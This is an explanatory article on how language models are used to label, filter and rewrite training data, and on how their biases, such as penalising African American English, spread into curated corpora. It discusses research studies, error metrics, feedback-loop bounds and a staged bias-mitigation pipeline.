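# Using language models to curate training data without adding their own bias

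## Data curation, language models and the kinds of bias involved

A large language model learns by predicting the next word across trillions of words of text. Before training starts, developers select, label, filter and sometimes alter that text, which is called data curation. For years they relied on hand-written rules, small statistical classifiers and human labellers. Other language models now do much of this work, and they have biases of their own. The curating model helps prepare the text that the trained model learns from.

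The change took about three years. *The Evolution of LLM Adoption in Industry Data Curation Practices* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a spring 2023 survey of 84 Google employees, 61% of whom rarely or never used language-model tools for development work. Google was restricting such tools at the time, and some respondents gave this as a reason. The following winter, the researchers interviewed ten data specialists and tool builders, who could imagine using a model to label text but had not yet done so at scale. By 2024 the researchers were finding "silver" datasets, whose labels come mostly from language models, alongside "golden" ones that subject experts label by hand.

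### From the web to the training run

Developers rarely publish the details of their curation. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is an exception and documents the making of six open models. The raw text comes from several web crawls and from sources such as Wikipedia, patents, court records and scientific papers. Software identifies the language of each web page, drops some pages based on their URLs, and removes stray lines, low-quality documents and personal information. It then deletes duplicates across the whole collection, keeping the copy from the source that ranks highest on a fixed list.

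Three small classifiers then scored 7.75 billion web documents for quality. Each score fell into one of 20 buckets, and a document's highest bucket decided its tier, so one high score was enough to put it in a high tier. The top tier held about 980 billion of the 6.75 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Two more classifiers sorted the documents by topic and by format, with 24 categories for each. The team used labels like these to build its training subsets. To decide how much web text, mathematics and code to include, it trained small models on candidate mixes and extrapolated their benchmark scores to a full-size model.

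None of those five classifiers is a large language model, but one of the three quality scores, FineWeb-Edu, comes from a classifier trained on a large language model's scores. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste et al., 2026) describes this method, which it calls the dominant one since 2024. A large language model scores a sample of documents for educational value, a small classifier learns to reproduce those scores, and developers run the classifier over all the documents and keep those that pass a threshold. Filtering this way is known to favour history and science and to remove writing about entertainment, business and travel. The score therefore partly measures subject matter, and this bias carries over to every corpus filtered with it.

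### Four jobs for a curating model

A language model can do four jobs in this process: it can propose vocabulary, label, filter or rewrite.

A language model can propose vocabulary, generating the words that simpler software then uses to search the corpus. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model. They had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, generate key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A plain text search then found every training document with two or more of the terms, and the researchers removed all of those documents, 8.42% of the main corpus. For a smaller dataset used late in training, they also tried a less strict version, in which a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and let some back in. The main corpus had no such review, so Llama's terms determined what was removed from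 it, even though Llama never read it.

Labelling describes a document and leaves the decision about it for later. Idahl and colleagues trained small language models, the largest with four billion parameters, to fill in 18 fields for each document, including its depth of reasoning, its commercial slant and the countries it concerns. They have released more than three billion of these annotations, which developers can use to build their own filters, for instance to select documents with deep reasoning and no personal data. Often the curating model labels only a sample. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) used Qwen2.5-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to score 700,000 documents for educational quality and toxicity for its Portuguese-language models, then trained lightweight classifiers on those scores to label the rest.

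When the curating model filters, its score decides whether a document stays. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic used a small language model to score every document in a training set for dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed those that scored above a threshold. They trained one model on the filtered text and another on the unfiltered text. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, where guessing gives 25%, the model trained on filtered text scored 30.8%, compared with 33.7% for the other. Its general abilities were not significantly worse.

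Rewriting gives the curating model the most opportunity to add its own bias. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how NVIDIA had an Alibaba model rephrase web pages of fairly high quality from 110 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Using five prompts, the model produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. That is too much text for people to read in full, whereas one person can read a list of proposed key terms in an afternoon.

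In practice, one model may do several of these jobs. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) used a single Google model, Gemma-4-31B-it, to produce training text in twelve Indian languages. The model translated English documents, compared each translation with its source and scored it from 0 to 100. Translations that scored 75 or more were kept. The model rewrote the rest and checked them again, and only those that passed the second check were kept. NVIDIA concedes that a model that both translates and scores may favour its own translations. People reviewed samples to improve the prompts and checks, but they did not review every document.

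### Bias in the data and bias in the model

In this field, bias means systematic differences in the treatment of certain people or groups compared with others. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from a 2021 technical report by the standards bodies ISO and IEC, and distinguishes bias in the data from bias in the model. Data bias is a property of a dataset that leads a model trained on it to work better or worse for different groups. For example, a collection of job references might typically describe women with sentences like "She is a pleasure to have around" but discuss men's results. Model bias appears in what the trained model writes. Given two candidates with the same record, the model might write "Maria is warm and always willing to help" but praise Mark's analysis. The definition of data bias assumes that the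 flaw in the dataset will surface in the model, which may not happen.

Görge and colleagues list sixteen types of data bias and address two of them, representation bias and explicit stereotypes. Representation bias is the unequal presence of social groups in a dataset, so no single sentence can have it. "The surgeon said he would operate in the morning" is harmless, and it adds to a representation bias only if the corpus as a whole mentions men far more often than women. An explicit stereotype is a stated belief about the likely traits or behaviour of a social group, and a single sentence can contain one, such as "Old people can't learn to use a computer."

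Finding representation bias is mostly a matter of counting words, once someone has decided which ones to count, while finding explicit stereotypes requires reading the text. The types of bias also affect one another, as Görge and colleagues point out, and reducing one can worsen another. For example, deleting stereotyped sentences about old people also removes mentions of old people, which worsens their underrepresentation if the corpus already had few.

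People can't read billions of sentences, so developers use language models to find or remove bias in them. This is circular, because the curating model learned from web text that has these same biases. If a claim about some group appears throughout its training data, the model may miss that claim in a document, or add it to a paraphrase of a text that didn't contain it.

When a language model writes data in bulk, its habits can spread throughout that data. In one harmless case, the K2 Team had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, write millions of programming exercises, and 73% of them ended with "Good luck!", often with a rocket emoji. The team noticed and removed the phrase. It considers reading randomly chosen documents one of its most valuable practices. A habit of describing women by their looks would be much harder to catch, because it has no fixed wording to search for.

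### Prompts, reference labels and scores

Developers have two common ways to fit a language model to a curation task. In few-shot prompting, they put a handful of worked examples in the prompt for the model to imitate, which leaves the model itself unchanged. In fine-tuning, they train an existing model further on a smaller dataset, which can turn a general model into a specialised classifier. Researchers also use fine-tuning to test a curated dataset, since training a model from scratch costs far more.

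Researchers measure how well a curating model labels text by comparing its output with human reference labels, which people assigned to a sample of the same text. For example, people might mark 100 of 1,000 sentences as stereotypes, while the model flags 120, 80 of them correctly.

- Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are right: 80 of 120, or 0.67.
- Recall is the share of the real stereotypes that the model caught: 80 of 100, or 0.80.
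- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.73. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 for each class. The model scores 0.97 on the ordinary sentences, so its macro F1 is 0.85.
- Cohen's kappa is the agreement between two labellers beyond what chance would produce: $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The model and the people agree on 94% of the sentences, chance alone would give 80.4%, and kappa comes to 0.69. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

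Macro F1 and kappa are useful because stereotypes are rare in most text, which can make accuracy misleading. A model that never flagged anything would label 900 of the 1,000 sentences correctly, but its macro F1 would be 0.47 and its kappa zero.

These scores are only as good as the labels behind them. Idahl and colleagues report an overall agreement of 0.779 for their largest model, using a measure based mainly on a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. But their reference labels came from Google's Gemini-3-Pro, so the figure measures how closely a small model matches a big one, not how closely either matches careful human readers.

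Chen and colleagues ran into a related problem. They had no labelled documents, so they had a language model write some. On these, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached an F1 of 0.96, and the small fine-tuned classifier reached 0.94. But adding the prompted model as a second stage made the real filter worse, and the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on dangerous knowledge. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the generated ones. I would add that a gap of 0.02 on generated text is weak evidence that the prompted model is the better classifier.

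### Why developers examine data for bias

Bias in training data matters because it can hurt people. Language models are now used in medicine and education, and a bias that a model picks up from its data may lead to discrimination. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the example of software that scores applications for public permits or licences, where bias can keep whole groups from a public service.

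In the European Union, Article 10 of the AI Act also provides a legal reason, though only for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, their developers must examine training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases they identify. The article lists annotation, labelling and cleaning among the operations that need proper governance, and it makes no exception for labels that come from a language model. It also requires data that are "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, which differs from the standard in the definition of representation bias, equal numbers for every group.

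The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 according to the law firm Cooley, amended the Act but did not change these duties on bias. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI inside regulated products. The Omnibus also moved one provision from Article 10 to a new Article 4a and widened it. Developers of other AI systems and models may now also process sensitive personal data, such as data on religion or ethnic origin, where that is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but the article does not oblige them to look for bias. As far as these two articles go, a company that checks the web text behind a general-purpose chatbot for stereotypes does so by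 choice.

Görge and colleagues, most of them at the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (IAIS) in Germany, built a pipeline that finds and reduces representation bias and explicit stereotypes in text, and they cite the Act as a reason for building it. Almost every step uses language models. To keep the models from adding their own bias, the researchers give them only individual subtasks that are based on sociolinguistic research or that people can easily check.

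## How a model that labels or filters data passes on its bias

Every curating model makes mistakes, and a developer with plenty of data can tolerate many of them. Görge and colleagues aim their precaution at mistakes that affect one social group more often than another. Statisticians call this differential error, as opposed to random noise, which affects all groups equally.

### Random noise and differential error

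A hypothetical filter is meant to remove objectionable sentences from a corpus of 10,000 sentences about group A and 10,000 about group B. In each set, 500 sentences are objectionable, and the filter removes 80% of them. It also wrongly removes 2% of the harmless sentences about A and 8% of the harmless sentences about B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Objectionable sentences removed | 400 of 500 | 400 of 500 |
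| Harmless sentences removed | 190 of 9,500 | 760 of 9,500 |
| Share of removals that were right | 68% | 34% |
| Sentences left | 9,410 | 8,840 |

The filter classifies 94% of all sentences correctly, and its recall is the same for both groups. A developer who checks only those two numbers won't notice that the corpus, which started out balanced, now has 570 fewer sentences about B than about A.

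Now suppose that the filter wrongly removes 5% of the harmless sentences about each group, chosen at random. It removes 475 about A and 475 about B, for the same total of 950, and its accuracy is still 94%. But the numbers of sentences about the two groups remain equal, and the remaining text about each group resembles the original. The trained model gets a slightly smaller sample of the same text, and collecting more text makes up for that loss. Collecting more text does not correct differential error. In a corpus ten times as large, the first filter would remove 1,900 harmless sentences about A and 7,600 about B.

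An overall removal rate of 8% can hide a much higher rate for some of the sentences. If 1,000 of the 9,500 harmless sentences about B are in a dialect, the filter might remove 59% of those and 2% of the other 8,500, the same rate as for A. The total removed would still be 760, or 8%.

If the curating model only labels the sentences, the same errors do a different kind of damage. Let $p_g$ be the true share of objectionable sentences about group $g$, $t$ the share of these that the model catches, and $f_g$ the share of harmless sentences that it wrongly flags. The share of sentences it flags is then

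$$r_g = t\,p_g + f_g\,(1 - p_g).$$

When $f$ is the same for both groups, the difference in flagged shares is $r_B - r_A = (t - f)(p_B - p_A)$. As long as the model flags objectionable sentences more often than harmless ones, such errors shrink a real difference between the groups but cannot reverse it or create one where none exists. With the unequal rates in the example, the model flags 5.9% of the sentences about A and 11.6% of those about B, although 5% are objectionable in both groups. A classifier trained on these labels will fit them better if it treats any mention of B as a sign that a sentence is objectionable.

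### Labels that depend on who is speaking

In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) tested whether a labelling model's errors are random. They had 2,407 interviews in which Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts talked about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had labelled 789 of them by hand, marking each answer with codes for themes such as religious aspirations or low educational ambitions. The researchers asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, and two versions of Meta's Llama 2 to apply 19 of these codes. Each prompt defined one code in detail and included four worked examples with reasoning.

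The researchers then checked whether facts about the interviewees, such as refugee status, sex and education, predicted the models' errors. These facts would not predict random errors, but they did predict the errors of all three language models on many of the codes. The researchers also trained small classifiers on the sociologists' own coding, and these showed evidence of bias on only one of the 19 codes. The small classifiers were also more accurate, with an average F1 of 0.54 against 0.41 for ChatGPT.

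Errors of this kind can change what a dataset appears to show. In the sociologists' coding, refugees expressed low educational ambitions for their child more often than hosts did. ChatGPT's labels showed no such difference. They suggested instead that parents had lower ambitions for sons than for daughters, but the sociologists' coding gave no evidence of this. These models are long out of date, and they read machine translations of the interviews. Still, the errors were not random, even though the prompts were already narrow and carefully defined.

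Labels from people can be skewed too. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews research on African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar that many African Americans speak. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive. Telling human annotators a tweet's likely dialect made them less likely to call it offensive. The same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found racial bias in every one. A language model that got a perfect score against the human labels in such a dataset would have the same bias.

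One way around this is to compare two versions of the same text, which requires no human labels. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, put 35 short texts into both standard and African American English and asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about them. All 19 rated the African American English versions less professional in tone, and the average share of "yes" answers to that question was 77 percentage points lower than for the standard versions. On toxicity, the question closest to data filtering, 18 of the 19 answered "yes" more often for the African American English versions, by 9 points on average.

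Törnberg argues that nothing in the dialect's grammar justifies the penalty in the first result. This rejects a possible defence of the models, that professional tone is a matter of convention and they report the convention correctly. The defence would not apply to toxicity, because leaving out "is" does not make a harmless message toxic.

In a second experiment, Törnberg changed only the first names in 211 short biographies, and the gaps were much smaller. Eighteen of the 19 models rated people with typically Black names as more aggressive, but by just 1.2 points on average, and the gap was statistically significant for only one model. Across all models, questions and groups, 116 of 2,964 comparisons were significant. The agreement among so many models is suggestive, but they learn from much of the same web text, so their results are not 19 independent pieces of evidence.

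The two experiments gave opposite results on hiring. Every model rated people with Black or Arab names as more hireable than people with white names, but writing in dialect cut the hireability rating by 31 points on average. Törnberg suspects that developers trained their models against the bias that auditors most often look for, and overcorrected. If so, an auditor who tested only names would conclude that the models favour minorities. Asking the models to explain their labels doesn't help much, because they rarely mention the cues to identity. A small human-checked sample is also likely to miss the effect.

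Political labels can be skewed as well. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) warns that a labelling model with a fixed political lean, typically left-liberal, can under-represent some viewpoints. In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, Chatterjee (2026) compared how experts, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B labelled the ideology of news articles, and estimated how strongly an article's sentiment towards its topic affected the label. The models regularly exaggerated this effect relative to the experts, but fine-tuning them for the task often brought it closer to the experts' level. A classifier trained on the exaggerated labels might learn too crude a rule, such as that any gloomy article about immigration is right-wing. However, Llama also supplied the sentiment scores, so part of the exaggeration, at least in Llama's own labels, may arise because the same model judged both sentiment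 and ideology from the same words.

In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, however, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) found only small differences in how much models agreed with annotators of different genders, races and levels of education. They had three models label online comments and emails for toxicity, offensiveness and politeness, using three different prompts. The favoured group changed from one dataset to another. The models agreed slightly more with white annotators on offensiveness and with non-white annotators in one of the toxicity datasets. The best predictor by far of whether a model would agree with a given annotator was how much the human annotators disagreed among themselves. Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups' views is not a substantial concern.

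This is compatible with the dialect results. Brown and colleagues measured how often a model agrees with different groups of annotators, while Törnberg measured whose writing it judges more harshly. A model could agree equally often with Black and white annotators and still label harmless dialect toxic, especially if annotators in both groups make the same mistake. Brown and colleagues' comparison was also coarse, with only two categories each for gender, race and education. Nationality may matter more. In *Hate Personified*, Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5's hate-speech labels matched those of people in the United States, Britain and Australia better than those of people in South Africa and Singapore, even when the prompt named the country.

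### Filters that remove dialect

A filter deletes text based on judgements like these. Many quality filters predate the use of large language models for this job. They score a text by its similarity to a "high quality" reference corpus, as *AboutMe* (2024) describes, so whoever picks the corpus also picks which kind of English counts as good.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, looked for African American English in 12 open training corpora. In most of them, a dialect classifier found it in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents. The lowest figure, 0.0009%, came from FineWeb-Edu, which is selected from the larger FineWeb corpus by a classifier also called FineWeb-Edu. FineWeb had about 0.03%, roughly thirty times as much. Some of that drop must occur because the FineWeb-Edu classifier gives certain subjects higher scores.

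The researchers tested 16 filters on equal numbers of web texts that the dialect classifier had assigned to African American English and to White Mainstream English, the variety common on Wikipedia. Thirteen filters were more likely to remove the African American English texts. Six of the 16 used scores from language models, either directly or through a smaller classifier trained on their ratings. Two of the three exceptions were simple classifiers that used Wikipedia as an example of good text, so at least five of the six filters based on language models disfavoured African American English.

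Simple word lists can do this too. C4, a widely used web corpus, excludes every page that contains a term on a block list. According to counts from Deas and colleagues, the list removed 37% of the documents identified as African American English, compared with 8% of all documents. Sentences without a form of "to be", such as "he running", were the most common feature of the dialect before filtering but far less common in the text that remained. A model trained on C4 therefore gets fewer examples of the dialect, and those examples are less representative of it.

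These numbers depend on a dialect classifier that was built for tweets and does badly on web pages. Three native speakers read a sample of the texts it had picked out of C4. They found features of African American English in only 31% of the texts it had scored as 80% to 90% likely to be in that dialect, and in only 23% of those scored above 90%. Many of the misidentified texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which any decent quality filter ought to throw out. The filter test used texts from the same range of scores, so it may well overstate how badly the filters treat real dialect, and it can't show by how much.

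The same three readers also rated whether texts reinforced stereotypes about the dialect or its speakers. Their agreement was no better than chance (kappa = −0.02). Deas and colleagues had deliberately left the term loosely defined because they wanted personal views. But anyone who asks a language model to remove "stereotypes" without defining them is asking it to make a judgment on which three informed readers could not agree.

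Dialect text that passes the first filters can still be marked down later in development, when reward models score a language model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate at matching human preferences on African American English than on White Mainstream English, and often scored dialect texts below their mainstream counterparts.

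### What the trained model picks up

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, tested whether a skewed dataset skews the model trained on it, using text that a language model had written. They use "bias inheritance" to mean that biases in generated data spread to a model fine-tuned on it, and sometimes grow. A model has more influence when it writes training examples than when it labels them, so the effect of labelling alone is probably smaller.

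Their main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta, both to write training data and to learn from it. The model had to read a short biography and pick the person's profession from six options, including nurse, architect and software engineer. The training set had 3,600 biographies. In the baseline, all of them were real, with equal numbers of men and women. In the other versions, biographies written by Llama made up 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the set. The researchers tested each fine-tuned model on 1,800 real biographies, half of them about women.

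Adding generated biographies to the training data raised accuracy on men's biographies and lowered it on women's, whatever share of the data was generated and whichever prompt was used. After fine-tuning, the models also recommended higher salaries for both sexes, usually with a larger increase for men.

Most of the bias in this data was deliberate, because six of the seven prompts were designed to bring identity into the text. Some asked for the biography of a person of a given gender, age, culture or name. Others described two people in the same workplace and asked for a biography of "the outstanding one". Only one prompt, labelled neutral, just asked for a biography of, say, a nurse. The experiment therefore shows that a trained model can pick up bias from generated text, but it is much weaker evidence of how much bias an ordinary curation prompt would introduce.

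The neutral prompt is the most like an ordinary one, yet it led to the largest disparities in a test where the model chose whom to hire from a list of names. It had also made Llama write more biographies of women than of men in five of the six professions, so a shortage of women in the generated text can't explain why accuracy on women's biographies fell. A developer who counted the men and women in that data would have been checking for the wrong problem.

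The direction of the effect also depends on the model. In a larger experiment with GPT-4o-mini and 89,600 biographies, half of them generated, recommended salaries fell for men and rose for women, and the model chose women more often for jobs. Li and colleagues suggest that earlier training for fairness may explain the reversal. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model also shifted towards women, but four of Alibaba's Qwen models shifted towards men, and the salary gap generally widened with model size. Developers therefore can't assume they know which group will lose out, or that a bigger model will fix the bias.

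Cultural bias showed up only in some tests. Researchers fine-tuned models on survey questions about values, mixed with answers Llama gave while playing people from four cultures. On tasks that target prejudice directly, such as detecting misogyny or homophobia, performance dropped even when the share of generated data was small. On tasks such as detecting spam or vulgar language, small shares generally improved performance. Someone who tested only on tasks like spam detection would have concluded that the generated data helped the model.

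Li and colleagues tried three remedies during fine-tuning:

- **A warning.** They put a sentence in front of each generated text to say that it might contain bias, in the hope that the model would treat it with caution.
- **Masking.** They replaced words that reveal a group, such as "Arabic", with a placeholder, and turned "he" and "she" into "they".
- **A change to the training objective.** They added a penalty for the distance between real and generated text in the model's internal representation. If $\phi(x,y)$ is the vector that represents a question and its answer, the penalty is
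$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\phi(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[\phi(x,y)]\right)^2.$$

All three fixes recovered some of the lost accuracy on women's biographies. The warning worked best for biographies, and the penalty worked best for salaries and hiring. Masking was the weakest on gender because bias in the description of a person remains after the pronouns are removed. None of the three worked reliably for cultural bias. In some cases the warning seemed to backfire, perhaps by drawing the model's attention to the contrast between groups. The penalty compares only averages, so two sets of text can have the same average and still describe women quite differently. Li and colleagues conclude that fixes during fine-tuning are not enough for subtle biases and that developers must also take care over how they generate the data.

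### When models learn from earlier models' labels

The problem can grow if the trained model then prepares data for its successor. Li and colleagues repeated their gender experiment over several rounds, each time mixing new real biographies with an equal amount of text generated from the neutral prompt. The salary gap widened with each round, and accuracy eventually fell for men as well as women.

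Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out when this kind of growth stays limited. They imagine a dataset of photographs of women in healthcare, two thirds of them labeled "nurse", where nothing in a photograph shows whether the woman is a doctor or a nurse. A classifier that always picks the most likely label will label every new photograph "nurse". If there are as many new photographs as old ones, the share labeled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. A model that instead picks labels at random, in the proportions it has learned, will get more individual labels wrong, but it will label about two thirds of the new photographs "nurse", so the bias doesn't grow.

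They call a training method uniformly faithful if the bias in a model's outputs always stays within some margin $\delta$ of the bias in its training data. Suppose that each round adds $m$ new examples with human labels and $k$ with labels from the latest model, and that developers then retrain on everything collected so far. If $\delta$ does not grow as the dataset gets larger, the bias of every later model stays within

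$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

of the bias in the human labels.

To derive the bound, let $b$ be the dataset's excess bias in the long run, so that the model's is at most $b + \delta$. The human labels contribute no excess, and the model's labels make up a share $k/(m+k)$ of the data, so in the worst case $b = \frac{k}{m+k}(b + \delta)$. Solving this gives $b = \frac{k}{m}\delta$, and adding $\delta$ gives the bound on the model's excess bias. The limit is $2\delta$ if half of the new labels come from people and $5\delta$ if a fifth do. With no new human labels, $m$ is zero and there is no limit. Amplification therefore stays small when people keep supplying new labels and each model closely reproduces the proportions in its data.

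Taori and Hashimoto tested this on images and text. In a set of pictures, half of which showed dogs, a classifier's tendency to answer "dog" grew by only 0.8 percentage points over about 90 rounds, even though the model supplied 80% of the new labels. Its overall accuracy improved. A second dataset showed people doing things such as cooking. For the activities with mostly female labels, 70% of the labels were female, but the first model already answered "female" 90% of the time. With such a large initial $\delta$, the bound did not rule out any outcome, and within 16 rounds the model answered "female" 97% of the time. That share still reached 95% when people supplied half of the new labels. For activities with mostly male labels, the model's predictions became more male.

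The text experiment used GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, to complete sentences. When the model sampled its words with some randomness, the toxicity of its output did not change over the rounds. When it searched for the most probable continuation, the average number of quotation marks per output rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which exceeded the theoretical limit. Training the model for far longer than usual, so that it reproduced its training data more closely, largely prevented this increase. But its writing became less coherent, and it copied more of that data word for word.

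Curating models often work like the classifier that calls everyone a nurse. Törnberg, for example, set the 19 models' randomness to zero wherever possible. This is sensible for consistent labels, but it gives every borderline text of the same kind the same answer. Choosing labels at random would protect the proportions but produce more wrong labels, which few developers would accept in a safety filter. The theorem would not cover a filter anyway, because it applies only if the mix of inputs stays the same from round to round and only the labels change. A filter that removes more of the harmless text about one group than about others changes the inputs.

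## Dividing the work so that the model gets only narrow, checkable tasks

A developer who asks a language model whether a sentence is biased lets the model decide what counts as bias. Görge and colleagues try to avoid this by splitting the work into subtasks. They give language models only the subtasks that are based on research in sociolinguistics (the study of how language and society affect each other) or whose results people can easily check.

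The theory condition limits what the model has to decide. A model asked whether "Women can't drive in the rain" is a stereotype applies whatever notion of a stereotype it picked up in training. Whether "women" is a noun and refers to a whole group is a narrower question, and linguists have already settled what its terms mean. The checking condition lets people catch wrong answers with reasonable effort, though it doesn't limit the question itself. When a model lists "nurse" as a word for women, anyone reading the list can strike it out.

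A subtask needs to be checkable, but it doesn't need to be based on theory. Any fluent reader can judge whether a sentence still reads well after "he" becomes "she", without knowing any sociolinguistics. Subtasks that are based on theory but hard to check are riskier. In one prompt, Görge and colleagues ask whether a sentence states facts or reflects beliefs that people hold about a group, a distinction that follows from their definition of a stereotype, which comes from psychology. One of their worked examples says that women who stay in science fight harder than their male peers just to do their work. They class this as a belief, and so as a stereotype, but many women scientists might call it a fact. To answer such a question, a model has to decide which claims about a group are true, and its own bias can easily affect that decision.

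People can also check a model's judgments only where they agree with each other. In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), people rated simulated medical consultations from 1 to 5 for naturalness, fluency and coherence. Their intraclass correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement, were 0.13, −0.13 and −0.04. GPT-4o-mini and human examiners agreed better when they scored consultations with a clinical exam's checklist, reaching 0.41 overall and 0.85 at stations with only a patient and no documents. The samples were small, with 12 dialogues for the 1-to-5 ratings. Still, nobody can validate a model's fluency scores against raters who disagree this much.

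### The pipeline step by step

The pipeline takes a collection of documents and one attribute, such as gender, age or religion, divided into groups. Its four components run in a fixed order.

The word-list component collects category labels for each group, which are words that refer to the group or to a person as a member of it, such as "pensioner" for old people. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 proposes candidates, code discards those that never occur in a reference corpus, and a person reviews a shortlist. Developers who already have a good list can skip this component.

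The measurement component uses no language model. Code splits the documents into sentences, counts the listed words and computes the Demographic Representation score (DR). DR is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of mentions and an equal share. If 70% of mentions are of men and 30% are of women, DR is 0.2, and equal shares would give 0. Code also flags every sentence that contains a listed word, and only flagged sentences go on to the later components. In "She is a woman. They are known to be bad drivers", the second sentence contains the stereotype but no listed word, so the pipeline misses it.

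The stereotype component uses two models. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, answers six questions about each flagged sentence, the last of which is whether it contains a stereotype. If Qwen answers yes to that last question, Llama 3.3 70B answers ten questions about linguistic indicators, which are features of wording that signal a stereotype, such as whether the sentence describes a lasting trait or a single event. These ten questions come largely from the Social Categories and Stereotypes Communication (SCSC) framework, a 2019 account by Beukeboom and Burgers of how language conveys stereotypes. Code combines Llama's answers into a score from 0 to 1 and marks the sentence for removal if the score exceeds a threshold.

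The last component is counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), which swaps group words to even out how often each group is mentioned. Code calculates how many swaps the dataset needs. It skips sentences that contain years or certain political or historical terms, because a swap there could falsify history. A language model picks the replacement word from the approved list in 80% of cases, and code picks one at random in the rest. A model then judges whether the new sentence is grammatical and factually correct.

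Each component adds its findings to a record attached to the sentence and leaves the original text unchanged. At the end, code builds the new dataset from these records. Görge and colleagues do not say which condition each step meets, so the last column of this table is based on their prompts.

| Step | Who or what does it | Condition met |
|---|---|---|
| Propose category labels | GPT-4.1 | Both: the term has a published definition, and people can read the list |
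| Drop words that do not occur in the corpus | Code | n/a |
| Accept or reject the shortlisted words | Person | n/a |
| Count mentions, compute DR, flag sentences | Code | n/a |
| Screen flagged sentences for stereotypes | Qwen2.5-7B | Theory, in part: the definition is fixed, but the model gives an overall verdict |
| Answer questions about wording | Llama 3.3 70B | Theory, though one question goes beyond linguistics |
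| Weight the answers and compute a score | Code, with weights fitted to human rankings | n/a |
| Set the removal threshold | People, using sentences they have labelled | n/a |
| Select sentences for swapping | Code | n/a |
| Choose the replacement word | Language model (80%) or chance (20%) | Checking |
| Judge the new sentence | Language model | Checking, for grammar; facts can be harder |
| Assemble the new dataset | Code | n/a |

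The models therefore do not control the definitions, the weights, the threshold or the final assembly. They cannot write new sentences, and they can change the text only by replacing one group word with another from the list.

The screening step fits the rule least well, because its last question requires the overall judgement that the rest of the design avoids. Görge and colleagues intend it as a coarse filter. Llama sees only the sentences that Qwen passes on, so it can overturn a "yes" but not a "no". In their test corpus, Qwen passed on only 6.6% of the sentences that mentioned a group. If Qwen recognised stereotypes about women more readily than stereotypes about old people, more of those about old people would stay in the data.

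The checking condition also has a gap, because it requires that people be able to check the results but doesn't require them to do it. A person reviewed every word on the final lists, but for the swapped sentences, one person judged random samples of 100.

### The case for narrow questions

Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid (2025), in *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models*, developed the questions about wording. They argue that limiting a model to linguistic features leaves less room for its own bias. This is plausible, but they did not test it, because they measured accuracy for each question, not for each social group.

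Evidence from one study suggests that narrow questions make errors easier to locate. Llama 3.3 70B was right 94.5% of the time about whether a sentence had a category label, but only 71.4% of the time about whether the description was abstract or concrete. When asked for the connotation of the label alone, the models often judged the tone of the whole sentence. A developer can respond to such specific errors by rewriting or dropping the question.

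Other researchers have made this a routine. *BiasTrace* (2026) uses a DeepSeek model to label reasoning in a study of how models reason their way to biased answers. The researchers compared its labels with human ones and dropped two kinds of label for which kappa stayed below 0.3. Görge and colleagues set no such minimum. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) compares human and model answers to each item on a checklist for appraising published studies, revises items and measures agreement again.

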